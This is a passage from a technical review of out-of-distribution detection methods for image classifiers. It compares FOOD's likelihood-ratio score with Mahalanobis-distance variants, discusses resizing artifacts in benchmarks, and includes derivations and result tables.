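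No independent group appears to have published a replication of either version's results. Cao and colleagues reused the ratio to filter face photographs, but four of them also co-wrote FOOD, and they tested it on a different task. Until someone repeats the August tests, the February results are the better guide to the ratio because they are more recent and come from the version that documents the final method.

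### What FOOD adds to the ratio

FOOD adds artificial OOD images, an extra output neuron for detection, and likelihoods from earlier layers. These layers may contain information that the penultimate features lack. Early layers respond to edges, textures and colours, and later layers discard much of this because it does not help to separate the classes. An unfamiliar camera or an unusual grain might therefore show up clearly in an early layer even when the final class signal is normal.

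The extra neuron is a logistic regression, which combines several scores $s_1,\dots,s_k$ into one probability:

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1s_1+\dots+w_ks_k)}}$$

Training sets the bias $b$ and the weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ so that OOD examples get a high probability and ID examples a low one.

Suppose the neuron combines only two scores, the final ratio and one early-layer likelihood, both shifted and scaled so that a typical ID image scores 0. If the bias is −4 and both weights are −1, a typical ID image gets an OOD probability of 1.8%. An image with a typical ratio but an early-layer score of −8 gets 98.2%, although it would be accepted on the ratio alone. The neuron can detect some inputs that are abnormal only in directions that don't affect the ratio.

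A logistic regression needs ID images and either OOD images or substitutes for them. Lee and colleagues tuned their layer weights on real OOD images or adversarial images. FOOD uses ID images that it has altered to lower their likelihood ratio, so it needs no OOD data.

But this also means that, by construction, all the artificial images lie below the boundary that 95% of ID images exceed, so the ratio already has a TNR95 of 100% on them before the regression is trained. The earlier layers can improve on this only for the 5% of ID images below the boundary, or if the alterations leave recognisable traces in those layers.

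Such traces are likely, because altering an image to change a network's output often produces fine pixel noise unless the method deliberately prevents it. The regression may therefore learn to treat this noise as a sign of an OOD image. That would help it detect images with similar noise, but it would not help much with a clean photograph of an unfamiliar object. Testing FOOD on clean and noisy versions of the same OOD images would show how much it depends on the noise.

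The four differences from softmax in the February table are due to the Gaussian layer and its ratio. Anything the full detector gains beyond the ratio's results comes from the additions. Amit and colleagues describe FOOD's overall performance as state-of-the-art. The ratio alone would not merit that description on LSUN, iSUN or Tiny ImageNet with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, because it misses about two thirds or more of those images. Most of the full detector's advantage on those datasets presumably comes from the additions.

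The code page of Amit and colleagues includes four methods for comparison: maximum softmax probability, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector with equal layer weights, Outlier Exposure, and a self-supervised detector. Equal weights make the comparison between the Mahalanobis detector and FOOD fair, since neither then needs real OOD images for tuning. But Lee and colleagues' best results relied partly on tuning those weights.

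Amit and colleagues also emphasise the method's speed. Even with 100 classes, the Gaussian layer needs less than a thousandth as many multiplications as the rest of a ResNet-34. The extra neuron adds only one multiplication per score, although the likelihoods from earlier layers take somewhat more computation.

Detectors that perturb the input are much slower. ODIN, the detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters each image to raise its confidence before scoring it. This requires a forward pass, a backward pass to find the alteration, and a second forward pass on the altered image. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one, so the whole process takes about four times as long as classification alone. Lee and colleagues' full detector perturbs its inputs in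 the same way. FOOD needs to alter images only during training, so once deployed it classifies and scores an input in a single pass.

### Traces of resizing

CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so larger OOD images have to be cropped or shrunk to fit. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (ODIN) introduced two versions each of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, one of random crops and one of whole images shrunk to fit. GLOD used the shrunk versions, and Amit and colleagues took the dataset links on their code page from ODIN's repository.

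*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that the older test sets used nearest-neighbour resizing. To shrink an image from 256 to 32 pixels across, this method keeps one pixel from each 8-by-8 block and discards the other 63. Smoother methods, such as bilinear or bicubic interpolation, blend neighbouring pixels. If the kept pixels fall on opposite sides of fine details, the small image looks grainier than the CIFAR photographs.

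*CSI* (2020) tested how much this graininess gives away. Its score needs no neural network, only the total variation of an image, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal N}\lVert x^{(i)}-x^{(j)}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal N$ contains all pairs of neighbouring pixels. A row with brightness values 10, 12, 14 and 16 has a total variation of 12, but a grainy row with values 10, 30, 14 and 34 has one of 1,056. The score is the absolute difference between an image's total variation and the average over the training images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it gave these AUROCs:

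| OOD dataset | AUROC of the smoothness score |
|---|---:|
| LSUN, older resized version | 95.70% |
| ImageNet, older resized version | 90.53% |
| SVHN | 85.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.14% |
| ImageNet, corrected version | 52.76% |
| LSUN, corrected version | 44.13% |

A score that uses no information about objects detects the older LSUN images very well, but does no better than chance once the images are resized properly. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) had already made a similar point with three Gaussians fitted to raw pixels. These Gaussians detected resized LSUN, resized Tiny ImageNet and iSUN with an average precision of about 99%. Average precision is high if nearly all the inputs ranked as most anomalous are OOD.

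Neural detectors benefit from the same traces. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the same LSUN images by several methods and showed them to ResNet-34 networks. One of the detectors, Gram matrices, compares the correlations between features in many layers with their usual range on the training data. Another, the energy score, is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Converted to TNR95, the results are:

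| ID dataset | Detector | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 58.5% | 52.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 71.4% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrices | 98.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 31.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 47.6% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrices | 61.3% | 21.9% | 22.4% |

With CIFAR-10, the Gram matrices detector loses almost half its detections when the resizing is smooth, and then performs about as well as softmax. FOOD also depends on information from many layers, but it uses that information differently, so it may not lose as much. Still, a high score for FOOD on the older files is only weak evidence that it recognises unfamiliar objects.

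The ratio alone uses only the penultimate features, so it may depend less on grain. Its results with CIFAR-100 could still be too high, because softmax also loses 11 to 15 points in this test. If the ratio lost as much, its TNR95 on LSUN would fall from 34.7% to about 20–24%, and it might not keep its lead over softmax. Nobody appears to have run that comparison.

*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* corrected a benchmark in steps and measured how near-perfect scores changed. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and the older Tiny ImageNet test images as OOD data, ODIN had a TNR95 of 99.5%. Replacing the test images with the same dataset's validation images, still with nearest-neighbour resizing, reduced it to 85.7%. Switching to bilinear resizing reduced it to 50.1%, and counting images of CIFAR-10 classes as ID reduced it to 45.0%. The energy score fell from 98.4% to 49.4% over the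 same steps.

The first step changed neither the dataset nor the resizing method, yet the drop was large. A score near 100% on these images can therefore depend on the particular set of files used. GLOD's perfect results on the resized datasets are thus less informative, even if Amit and colleagues measured them correctly. This dependence does not explain why the ratio's scores fell later, because FOOD's tests also used resized images.

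The problem extends beyond small images. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank photographs from large web collections to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged them again and kept only the difference from the originals. A ConvNeXt V2 network trained on these difference images, which contain traces of resizing, identified the collection an image came from with 88.46% accuracy. The same kind of network trained on the original photographs reached 84.21%.

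### Unfamiliar style and unfamiliar classes

The SVHN house-number images don't have this problem, because they are already 32 by 32 pixels in the version used for these tests. The ratio's gain of 37.2 points on them is its strongest result in the February version. But they differ from the training photographs in both content and style, and the smoothness score's AUROC of 85.88% shows that style alone is enough to detect many of them. Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC only about four points higher, 89.89%, for softmax, which used a whole trained network.

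Many detectors respond more to style than to new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K, chosen to look like ImageNet photographs, with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar ImageNet classes in unfamiliar styles. When the two kinds of image were equally distant from the training data in a separate network's features, modern detectors responded more strongly to the change in style. Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich left the predicted class unchanged but lowered the image's rank by 38.4% under one detector and 39.6% under another. The study did not include the ratio, so it is unclear how much of the ratio's gain on house numbers comes from detecting new classes rather than a change in style.

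A test of CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 would have helped separate the two explanations, because these datasets differ in their classes but hardly in style. The smoothness score's AUROC between them is 52.14%, close to chance. GLOD did not test this pair in either direction, and the February results for the ratio also omit it.

The anchoring paper shows how different the results can be. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* gives the following TNR95 for four established detectors, first averaged over seven OOD datasets and then for CIFAR-10 alone:

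| Detector | Average of seven OOD datasets | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis, tuned with outliers | 75.6% | 20.2% |
| Gram matrices | 50.1% | 16.9% |
| ODIN | 39.2% | 18.7% |
| Energy | 29.0% | 19.1% |

The detectors differ by almost 47 points on average but by just over three points on CIFAR-10. Most of the seven datasets are easy to tell apart by appearance, and several are the older resized ones. A large lead on them is therefore almost no evidence of how well a detector handles near-OOD inputs.

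Tiny ImageNet, which OpenOOD classes as near-OOD for both CIFAR datasets, is the closest thing to a near-OOD test in the February results. The test is imperfect because the older files contain resizing traces that should help a detector. Even so, the ratio does worst on this dataset and leads softmax by only 1.1 points. This is consistent with the expectation that the ratio has difficulty separating OOD features that are close to those of the known classes.

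*Detecting semantic anomalies* proposed a stricter test, in which OOD images come from the same dataset as the training images. It trained networks on related ImageNet classes, such as eleven of twelve breeds of hound, and used the remaining breed as the OOD class. It repeated this with each breed in turn so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one class. Random guessing would have an average precision of 8.33% in this test. Softmax reached 23.92% and ODIN 25.85%, far below the 99% that Gaussians on raw pixels achieved on the resized datasets.

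Such a test would suit the ratio well, because a held-out breed shares its photographic style with the other breeds and often has features close to theirs. It would also require little training for FOOD, which can convert an existing classifier in a few epochs, although each held-out class needs its own classifier. Holding out one CIFAR-100 class at a time would also show which unfamiliar classes fall near the centre of the class means and which fall inside a known cluster, which an average over LSUN or SVHN images cannot show.

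## How does it compare with other scores built from the same Gaussians?

Class means and a covariance matrix are enough to compute many OOD scores besides the LLR. With a tied covariance, the best-known ones all use an input's squared Mahalanobis distances $D_c$ to the class means. They treat a short distance to the predicted class $\hat c$ as evidence that the input is ID, but differ in what they compare that distance with.

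### Scores without a comparison

The nearest-class distance, the score in Lee and colleagues' detector, uses only $-D_{\hat c}$ and ignores the other classes. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested it on altered recordings of brain activity. The distance beat scores based on the network's predictions when the alteration was resampling, shuffled channels or a different reference electrode. It did worse than chance when the alteration was a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. The filter also weakens the signal, which might shrink the features and bring them closer to the class means.

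Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses every class but still makes no comparison. GEM, short for Gaussian mixture based energy measurement, adds up the class densities:

$$\mathrm{GEM}=\log\sum_c e^{-D_c/2}$$

If the classes are equally common and Gaussian with a tied covariance, GEM equals the log-density of the ID data plus a constant. Thresholding GEM is then equivalent to thresholding the true ID density, which Morteza and Li call the ideal classifier. But by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that classifier is optimal only if the OOD density is constant.

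In practice GEM is almost the same score as the nearest-class distance. The sum inside GEM's logarithm is at least as large as its largest term and at most $C$ times as large, so GEM exceeds $-D_{\hat c}/2$ by at most $\log C$, or 4.6 for 100 classes. The excess is usually far smaller. For example, if the second-nearest class has a squared distance 10 higher than the nearest, that class adds only 0.007. Morteza and Li reported an average AUROC of 82.67% for GEM on six OOD datasets with a CIFAR-100 network, compared with 82.70% for the nearest-class distance. With CIFAR-10 the figures were 93.23% and 93.24%.

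When an input moves closer to a second class, its GEM score rises because the input becomes more likely under the mixture, but its LLR falls because the input fits the predicted class less distinctively. The near tie between the two methods doesn't show which behavior is better, because the other classes barely affect GEM.

### One background Gaussian for every input

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, kept the likelihood-ratio form but replaced the other classes with a single background. Jie Ren had earlier led the work on genetic sequences that divided the likelihood by that of a background model. The 2021 version applies the same idea to a classifier's features. It fits one Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the squared distance to that Gaussian, $D_0$:

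$$S_{\text{rel}}=-(D_{\hat c}-D_0)=D_0-D_{\hat c}$$

This score is the relative Mahalanobis distance with its sign changed, so that a high score means in-distribution. Up to a factor of two and a constant, it is the log-ratio of the predicted class's density to the background density.

The background is wider than the Gaussian implicit in the LLR. With a tied covariance $\Sigma$, the other classes in the LLR combine into a Gaussian that also has covariance $\Sigma$, so it is no wider than a single class. The Gaussian fitted to all the training data also has to cover the distances between classes. If a share $\pi_c$ of the data belongs to class $c$ and $\mu_0$ is the overall mean, its covariance is

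$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+\sum_c\pi_c(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top$$

The second term is positive in directions that separate the class means and zero in all others. Directions that carry no information about the class therefore contribute equally to $D_0$ and $D_{\hat c}$, and these contributions cancel, as in the LLR. In directions that separate the classes, the background is wider than the class, so as an input moves outwards, the predicted class's distance grows faster than the background's and the score eventually falls.

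The earlier example with three classes around the origin shows the difference. The means are 4 from the origin and every class has the identity covariance, so the background has variances of 9, 9 and 1. The thresholds that keep 95% of ID inputs are about −7.8 for the nearest-class distance, −3.9 for GEM, −4.0 for the relative distance and 14.1 for the LLR. The table shows each score, with rejected inputs in italics:

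| Features | Nearest-class | GEM | Relative | LLR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (4, 0, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 24 |
| (0, 0, 0), the centre | *−16* | *−6.9* | *−16* | *0* |
| (12, 0, 0), too far out | *−64* | *−32* | *−48* | 72 |
| (4, 0, 8), off to the side | *−64* | *−32* | 1.8 | 24 |
| (4, 4√3, 0), between two classes | *−48* | *−23.3* | *−40.9* | 24 |

The relative distance accepts inputs inside three round columns, one through each class mean, that extend without limit along the uninformative third axis. Like the LLR, it is unaffected by displacement along that axis, but it rejects inputs that lie too far out or between two classes.

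The relative score also avoids the LLR's problem with a class that lies between others. For classes at −10, 0 and 10 with a variance of 1, the LLR was 50 everywhere in the middle class's region. The relative score falls from 0 at the class mean to −24.6 at the region's boundary, because the background Gaussian, with a variance of 67.7, is much wider than the middle class's.

With many classes, though, the background is hardly wider than a class. Suppose the class means are equally spaced at a distance $R$ from the centre, with identity covariance. The differences between classes then add $b=R^2/(C-1)$ to the variance in each of the $C-1$ directions that separate them. If $f_s$ is the part of the centred features in those directions,

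$$S_{\text{rel}}=\frac{2(C-1)}{C}\,\mathrm{LLR}-R^2-\frac{b}{1+b}\lVert f_s\rVert^2$$

The relative distance is therefore the LLR, rescaled and shifted, minus a penalty for large features. At the values of $R$ needed for good detection in the earlier calculation, $b$ is 1.98 for ten classes but only 0.03 for a thousand. With a thousand classes, the penalty varies by about 1.4 across ID inputs, while the LLR term varies by about 11, so the two scores rank most inputs similarly.

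The relative score's protection against inputs that lie too far out also weakens as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, the score along the direction of a class mean keeps rising until the input is 1.5 times as far from the centre as that mean. The factor is 5.1 with a hundred classes and 34 with a thousand. Real classes are rarely spaced as evenly as these figures assume, so the background may be much wider in a few directions, such as those that separate animals from vehicles.

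### What the background removes

To find out why the plain distance fails on near-OOD inputs, Ren and colleagues split it into contributions from the eigenvectors of the tied covariance. These are perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_d$, the variance in that direction. If $l_d$ is the input's displacement from the class mean along direction $d$, then

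$$D_{\hat c}=\sum_d\frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

The experiment used a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images had clearly larger contributions on average than ID images. In the remaining directions the averages were similar, but there were so many of these directions that they made up much of the total and obscured the difference. Subtracting $D_0$ reduced the contributions from these remaining directions to nearly zero.

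A simulation supported this explanation. When ID and OOD data differed in only one of many features, the nearest-class distance reached an AUROC of 83.13% and the relative distance reached 100%. This result also supports one part of the LLR's design, because the LLR with a tied covariance removes the same uninformative directions. The simulation did not test the comparison with the other classes.

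For networks trained from scratch, the relative distance was better on all three near-OOD tests:

| ID and OOD data | Nearest-class AUROC | Relative AUROC | Softmax AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Known and new bacteria | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |

The score became popular because of its 6.1-point gain in the first row, but it beats softmax there by only 0.9 points, so the background Gaussian mostly corrected a weakness of the plain distance. On the bacteria, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66.19% early in training to 53.10% by the end, while test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The relative distance improved as accuracy rose.

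The relative distance often lost its advantage when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained models on the ID data. With a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images, the nearest-class distance reached 94.42% and the relative distance 93.09%. With the two datasets swapped, they reached 99.87% and 98.82%. On CLINC, a test of unfamiliar requests to a text-based assistant, they reached 97.92% and 97.62%. Before fine-tuning, the relative distance had been ahead by 12.7 points on the first test and 16.5 on CLINC.

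They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish the classes, so the background has little left to cancel. The gain persisted on the bacteria (72.04% against 55.87%). It also appears to persist for a BiT network on CIFAR-100 (84.60% against 81.37%), but both numbers are identical to those for the same network before fine-tuning, so one pair may be a copying error. FOOD also fine-tunes its network on the ID data, so cancelling uninformative directions may help its LLR less than it would help a score on untuned features.

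Another way to handle uninformative directions is to delete them, as *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) does for CLIP models without fine-tuning. ReMaD is a reduced-rank distance, not a relative one, despite its name. It keeps the directions that together account for 99% or 95% of the within-class variance, depending on how slowly the variance tails off. It then scores an input by its distance to the nearest class in the smaller space.

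ReMaD beat both the Euclidean and the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. With the MetaCLIP2 model and ImageNet as ID data, it raised the far-OOD AUROC from 82.83% to 90.64% and the near-OOD AUROC from 73.93% to 75.94%. Bolluyt and Comaniciu did not compare ReMaD with the relative distance, so it is unclear whether deleting directions works better than subtracting a background.

### Features of equal length

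The distance can also fail because feature vectors vary in length. Under a Gaussian with many features, almost all vectors have nearly the same length. For instance, a vector of 1,024 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1 has a length of about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. *Mahalanobis++* found that the lengths of feature vectors from SwinV2-B, an image transformer, varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between ImageNet classes. Longer vectors got larger distances, whether the image was ID or OOD. Many OOD images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them as ID.

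This helps explain why accurate classifiers can be poor at detecting OOD inputs. SwinV2-B classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy, but the nearest-class distance in its features accepted 58.2% of the near-OOD images in NINCO. With an older vision transformer, which is 84.5% accurate, it accepted 31.3%. That network's feature lengths varied roughly as they would under a Gaussian.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its own length, both when estimating the Gaussians and when scoring an input. This also makes the tied covariance more realistic. The paper measured how much each class's variance differed from the shared one, on a scale where zero means perfect agreement. Normalising reduced the difference from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B but left it at 0.05 for the older transformer. The average FPR95 over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, where lower is better, changed as follows:

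| Score | Original features | Features of equal length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nearest-class distance | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative distance | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Normalising the features improved the nearest-class distance for 41 of the 44 networks and the relative distance for 39. It also helped with artificial images such as plain colours and noise, which often produce small features. With SwinV2-B, the original distance failed on 10 of 17 kinds of artificial image and the normalised distance on none, where failing means accepting at least 10% of the images of that kind.

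The relative distance was slightly ahead on the original features but four points behind on normalised ones. The background seems to have helped partly by compensating for differences in feature length, and once normalisation removed those differences, it seems to have removed more useful information than noise. The loss on SwinV2-B was largest on far-OOD images, at 8.1 points on Textures compared with 0.5 on SSB-hard, a near-OOD set. For DeiT3-B, another transformer, the background still helped slightly on both near-OOD sets but hurt on all three far-OOD sets.

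With a thousand equally spaced classes, the relative distance ranks inputs much as the LLR does. If the same is true of real ImageNet networks, an LLR with tied covariance would, like the relative distance, do worse on average than the normalised nearest-class distance.

Normalising would change the LLR too. In the three-class example, the input at (4, 0, 8) becomes (0.45, 0, 0.89), so its LLR drops to 45% of the value at the normalised class mean and it no longer looks typical. But the input at (12, 0, 0) and a very weak response such as (0.4, 0, 0), which the original LLR rejected, both become identical to the normalised class mean. The LLR would become somewhat more sensitive to sideways displacement but would lose the information in the length.

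### The variance of the class distances

*MahaVar*, by Kim and Yoon, extends the normalised distance to use the other classes again. They sorted each input's distances to all the class means from nearest to farthest. For ID images, the first distance was much smaller than the second, and the rest soon levelled off. For OOD images, the first distance stood out less. This pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with or without normalising.

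One small distance among many large ones gives a high variance, so MahaVar adds the variance of the distances to the nearest-class score:

$$S=-D_{\hat c}+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c[D_c]$$

The variance is over all $C$ classes, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ using validation data that included OOD images, which gave values between 0.05 and 0.1 for ImageNet. They acknowledge that such images are rarely available in deployment.

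Two theorems and a corollary support the score, all of which assume that the class means are equally spaced, as in neural collapse. The first theorem bounds the variance for an ID input whose features lie within a given radius of its class mean. As that radius shrinks to zero, the variance approaches $(C-1)K^4/C^2$, where $K$ is the distance between two class means. The second theorem shows that, for features of length one, any ID input has a higher variance than any OOD input whose feature vector is nearly perpendicular to every class mean.

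The second theorem's condition is hard to meet when there are many classes. The absolute cosine between the OOD features and each class mean must be below a threshold that is at most $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, which is 0.33 for ten classes and 0.032 for a thousand. With 2,048 features, a random direction would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.075 with at least one of a thousand class means. The theorem is therefore of little use for ImageNet, although the variance may still separate inputs that don't meet the condition.

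The corollary drops that condition but assumes that ID features lie entirely in the space spanned by the class means. No OOD input can then have a higher variance than an ID input. This follows from a formula in the proof. With equally spaced means of length $R$ around the origin and features of length one,

$$\mathrm{Var}_c[D_c]=\frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the squared feature length inside that space, and distances are Euclidean. The variance therefore measures how much of the feature vector relates to the known classes at all, without regard to which class it supports.

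The theory also requires subtracting the overall mean of the features before normalising, but MahaVar skips this step because it worsens detection for some networks. Centring reduced MahaVar's AUROC from 88.24% to 85.31% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but made almost no difference for two transformers.

### How the variance contains the ratio

With a tied covariance, the variance depends partly on the LLR. Let $\bar D$ be the average squared distance to the other $C-1$ classes, and $W$ the variance among those distances. Then $\bar D-D_{\hat c}=2\,\mathrm{LLR}$.

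The average over all $C$ distances lies close to $\bar D$ because only one of them belongs to the predicted class. The predicted class's distance is below the overall average by $\frac{C-1}{C}\cdot2\,\mathrm{LLR}$, and $\bar D$ is above it by $\frac1C\cdot2\,\mathrm{LLR}$. Squaring these deviations and weighting them by the number of classes gives the variance between the two groups:

$$\frac1C\Big(\frac{C-1}{C}\Big)^2(2\,\mathrm{LLR})^2+\frac{C-1}{C}\Big(\frac1C\Big)^2(2\,\mathrm{LLR})^2=\frac{4(C-1)}{C^2}\,\mathrm{LLR}^2$$

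The other classes' own spread adds the rest:

$$\mathrm{Var}_c[D_c]=\frac{4(C-1)}{C^2}\,\mathrm{LLR}^2+\frac{C-1}{C}\,W$$

The proof of the first theorem in *MahaVar* contains the same decomposition for Euclidean distances and equally spaced means, but does not relate it to the LLR.

In the three-class example, an input at a class mean has squared distances of 0, 48 and 48. Its LLR is 24, $W$ is zero, and both sides of the identity equal 512. The input between two classes, at $(4,4\sqrt3,0)$, has squared distances of 48, 48 and 144. Its LLR is also 24, which again contributes 512, but the spread between 48 and 144 adds 1,536, for a total of 2,048. The variance is therefore four times as high as at a class mean, even though the two nearest classes are equally likely under the Gaussian model.

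On ImageNet, Kim and Yoon measured these averages over a ResNet-50 and two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Variance alone, normalised features | 59.91% | 88.90% |
| Nearest-class distance, original features | 80.24% | 62.86% |
| The same plus variance | 86.76% | 52.33% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.75% | 47.42% |
| MahaVar (Mahalanobis++ plus variance) | 88.64% | 44.74% |

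The variance is a poor score alone but improves both versions of the distance. Like the background Gaussian, it helps much more on the original features, raising AUROC by 6.5 points there and by an average of 0.9 points after normalising. The gain after normalising was 1.2 points for both the ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 for ViT-B, which has too few features to space a thousand classes equally.

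These results are indirect evidence about the LLR because, with a thousand classes, the LLR contributes very little to the variance. In the identity, the squared LLR has a coefficient of 0.004 and the spread $W$ has a coefficient of 0.999. In the idealised model with original features and $R=5.54$, the LLR rejects 95% of OOD inputs around the centre, but its square accounts for only about 3% of a typical ID input's variance. Nearly all the rest is noise in the distances to the other classes. In that model, the LLR would have an AUROC of about 98% and the variance about 68%. The variance alone can therefore perform poorly even when the LLR performs well, and the gain from adding the variance may come from $W$ rather than the LLR.

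MahaVar's gains are also uneven. The average AUROC rose from 82.75% to 83.80% with CIFAR-100 as ID data, and from 90.80% to 91.12% with CIFAR-10. But when the CIFAR-10 network was tested on house numbers, AUROC fell from 90.24% to 85.18%, and the share of them accepted at the 95% threshold rose from 60.15% to 83.94%. Kim and Yoon had chosen the weight $\alpha$ on Tiny ImageNet images, and it evidently did not suit house numbers.

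They also tried dividing the variance by the nearest-class distance, which needs no $\alpha$ and no OOD images for tuning. On a ResNet-50 this ratio reached an AUROC of 88.40%, against 88.24% for the tuned sum.

### Close relatives of the ratio on OpenOOD v1.5

Nobody appears to have published results for the LLR itself on OpenOOD v1.5, but similar scores have been tested. Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) developed one in *NCDD* to detect diseases of the digestive tract with a network trained only on healthy landmarks, such as the pylorus at the stomach's exit. Diseased tissue often resembles healthy tissue, so they considered the distance to the nearest class insufficient. Their score is a weighted sum of the Euclidean distances to all class means except the nearest, minus a weighted distance to the nearest.

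NCDD is based on the same reasoning as the LLR, but it sums the other distances instead of averaging them. With equal weights and more than two classes, its score therefore rises for an input far enough from every class. Pokhrel and colleagues make the weights depend on the size of the features and tune two more constants for each dataset. They report better results than existing methods on two collections of endoscopy images.

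Kim and Yoon adapted this idea to normalised features with a tied covariance and tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

$$S_\beta=-D_{\hat c}+\beta\sum_{c\neq\hat c}D_c$$

At $\beta=1/999$, the sum becomes the average over the other classes and $S_\beta$ is exactly twice the LLR. Smaller positive values give a blend of the nearest-class distance and the LLR. With $w=999\beta$,

$$S_\beta=-(1-w)D_{\hat c}+2w\,\mathrm{LLR}$$

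The values of $\beta$ they tried included 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.001, which made $w$ about 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The score with $w$ near 1 is effectively the LLR. The best $\beta$ on the validation images was zero, so neither the LLR nor any blend they tried beat the nearest-class distance there.

This is the closest thing to a direct test, and the LLR did worse. But the test covered only one network, and $\beta$ was chosen on far-OOD images from OpenImage-O, where removing uninformative directions helps least. *MahaVar* gives no AUROC for the other values of $\beta$, so the LLR may have been only slightly worse. The test also used an ordinary softmax network with a tied covariance, whereas FOOD trains a Gaussian layer with separate diagonal covariances.

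Kim and Yoon then replaced the sum with the gap between the nearest and second-nearest classes, which is the comparison used in Cao and colleagues' version of the LLR with $k=1$. Adding this gap to the distance did not help either. Limiting the variance to the nearest classes also failed on this network. With 100 classes or fewer, the best weight for the variance was zero, and there was a clear gain only with all 1,000 classes. LogitGap, by contrast, worked better on CLIP without the lowest logits.

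fDBD, a score by Liu and Qin that Kim and Yoon used as a baseline, is another close relative with full benchmark results. It takes the gap between the top logit and each other logit, divides it by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors, averages over the other classes, and divides the result by the distance of the features from their overall mean. If the weight vectors are equally spaced, the first division is by a constant. What remains is the top logit minus the average of the others, which is the LLR's form with a tied covariance, divided by the size of the centred features. Kim and Yoon measured these average AUROCs, using the same three networks for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets:

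| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.75% | 78.71% | 89.94% |
| Nearest-class distance | 80.24% | 66.85% | 88.12% |
| fDBD | 84.52% | 80.78% | 88.59% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.75% | 82.75% | 90.80% |
| MahaVar | 88.64% | 83.80% | 91.12% |

fDBD beat softmax on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, and it trailed Mahalanobis++ on all three. MahaVar had the best average on ImageNet, but on the ResNet-50 alone, SCALE, a method that rescales the features before computing an energy score, reached 90.42% against MahaVar's 88.24%. SCALE dropped to 63.57% on Swin-B.

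The contrast with FOOD's results is again sharpest on house numbers. With a CIFAR-100 network, fDBD rejected 23.0% of them at the 95% threshold and softmax rejected 20.7%, a gain of 2.2 points before rounding. Amit and colleagues reported a gain of 37.2 points for the LLR on the same pair of datasets. The networks differ, and fDBD divides by feature size, which discards information that the LLR keeps. But if the larger gain is reproducible, it probably depends on FOOD's fine-tuned Gaussian layer, because the average gap between logits produces little of that gain in an ordinary network.

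## Are the features Gaussian, and does it matter?

The features of a class rarely follow its fitted Gaussian exactly. However, a density model can fit the features poorly and still rank inputs well for detection, and a good fit does not guarantee a good ranking. A misfit that badly distorts a single density can also have little effect on a likelihood ratio.

### Tests of normality and equal covariance

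In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) raised an early objection to the tied covariance. They trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two outputs. The two clusters had such different shapes that Ahuja and colleagues saw no need for a formal test. This one small network shows that softmax training does not guarantee a tied covariance, but it does not show how unequal the covariances usually are. *Mahalanobis++* measures how unequal the class variances are, and DeiT3-B scored 0.24, almost as high as SwinV2-B and far above the older vision transformer.

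Whether each cluster appears Gaussian depends heavily on the test. *GHOST* (2025) applied the univariate Shapiro–Wilk test to each feature within each class. The test rejected normality for 0.56% of these distributions in a Swin-T network, about 3% in two larger networks and 8.27% in a DenseNet-121.

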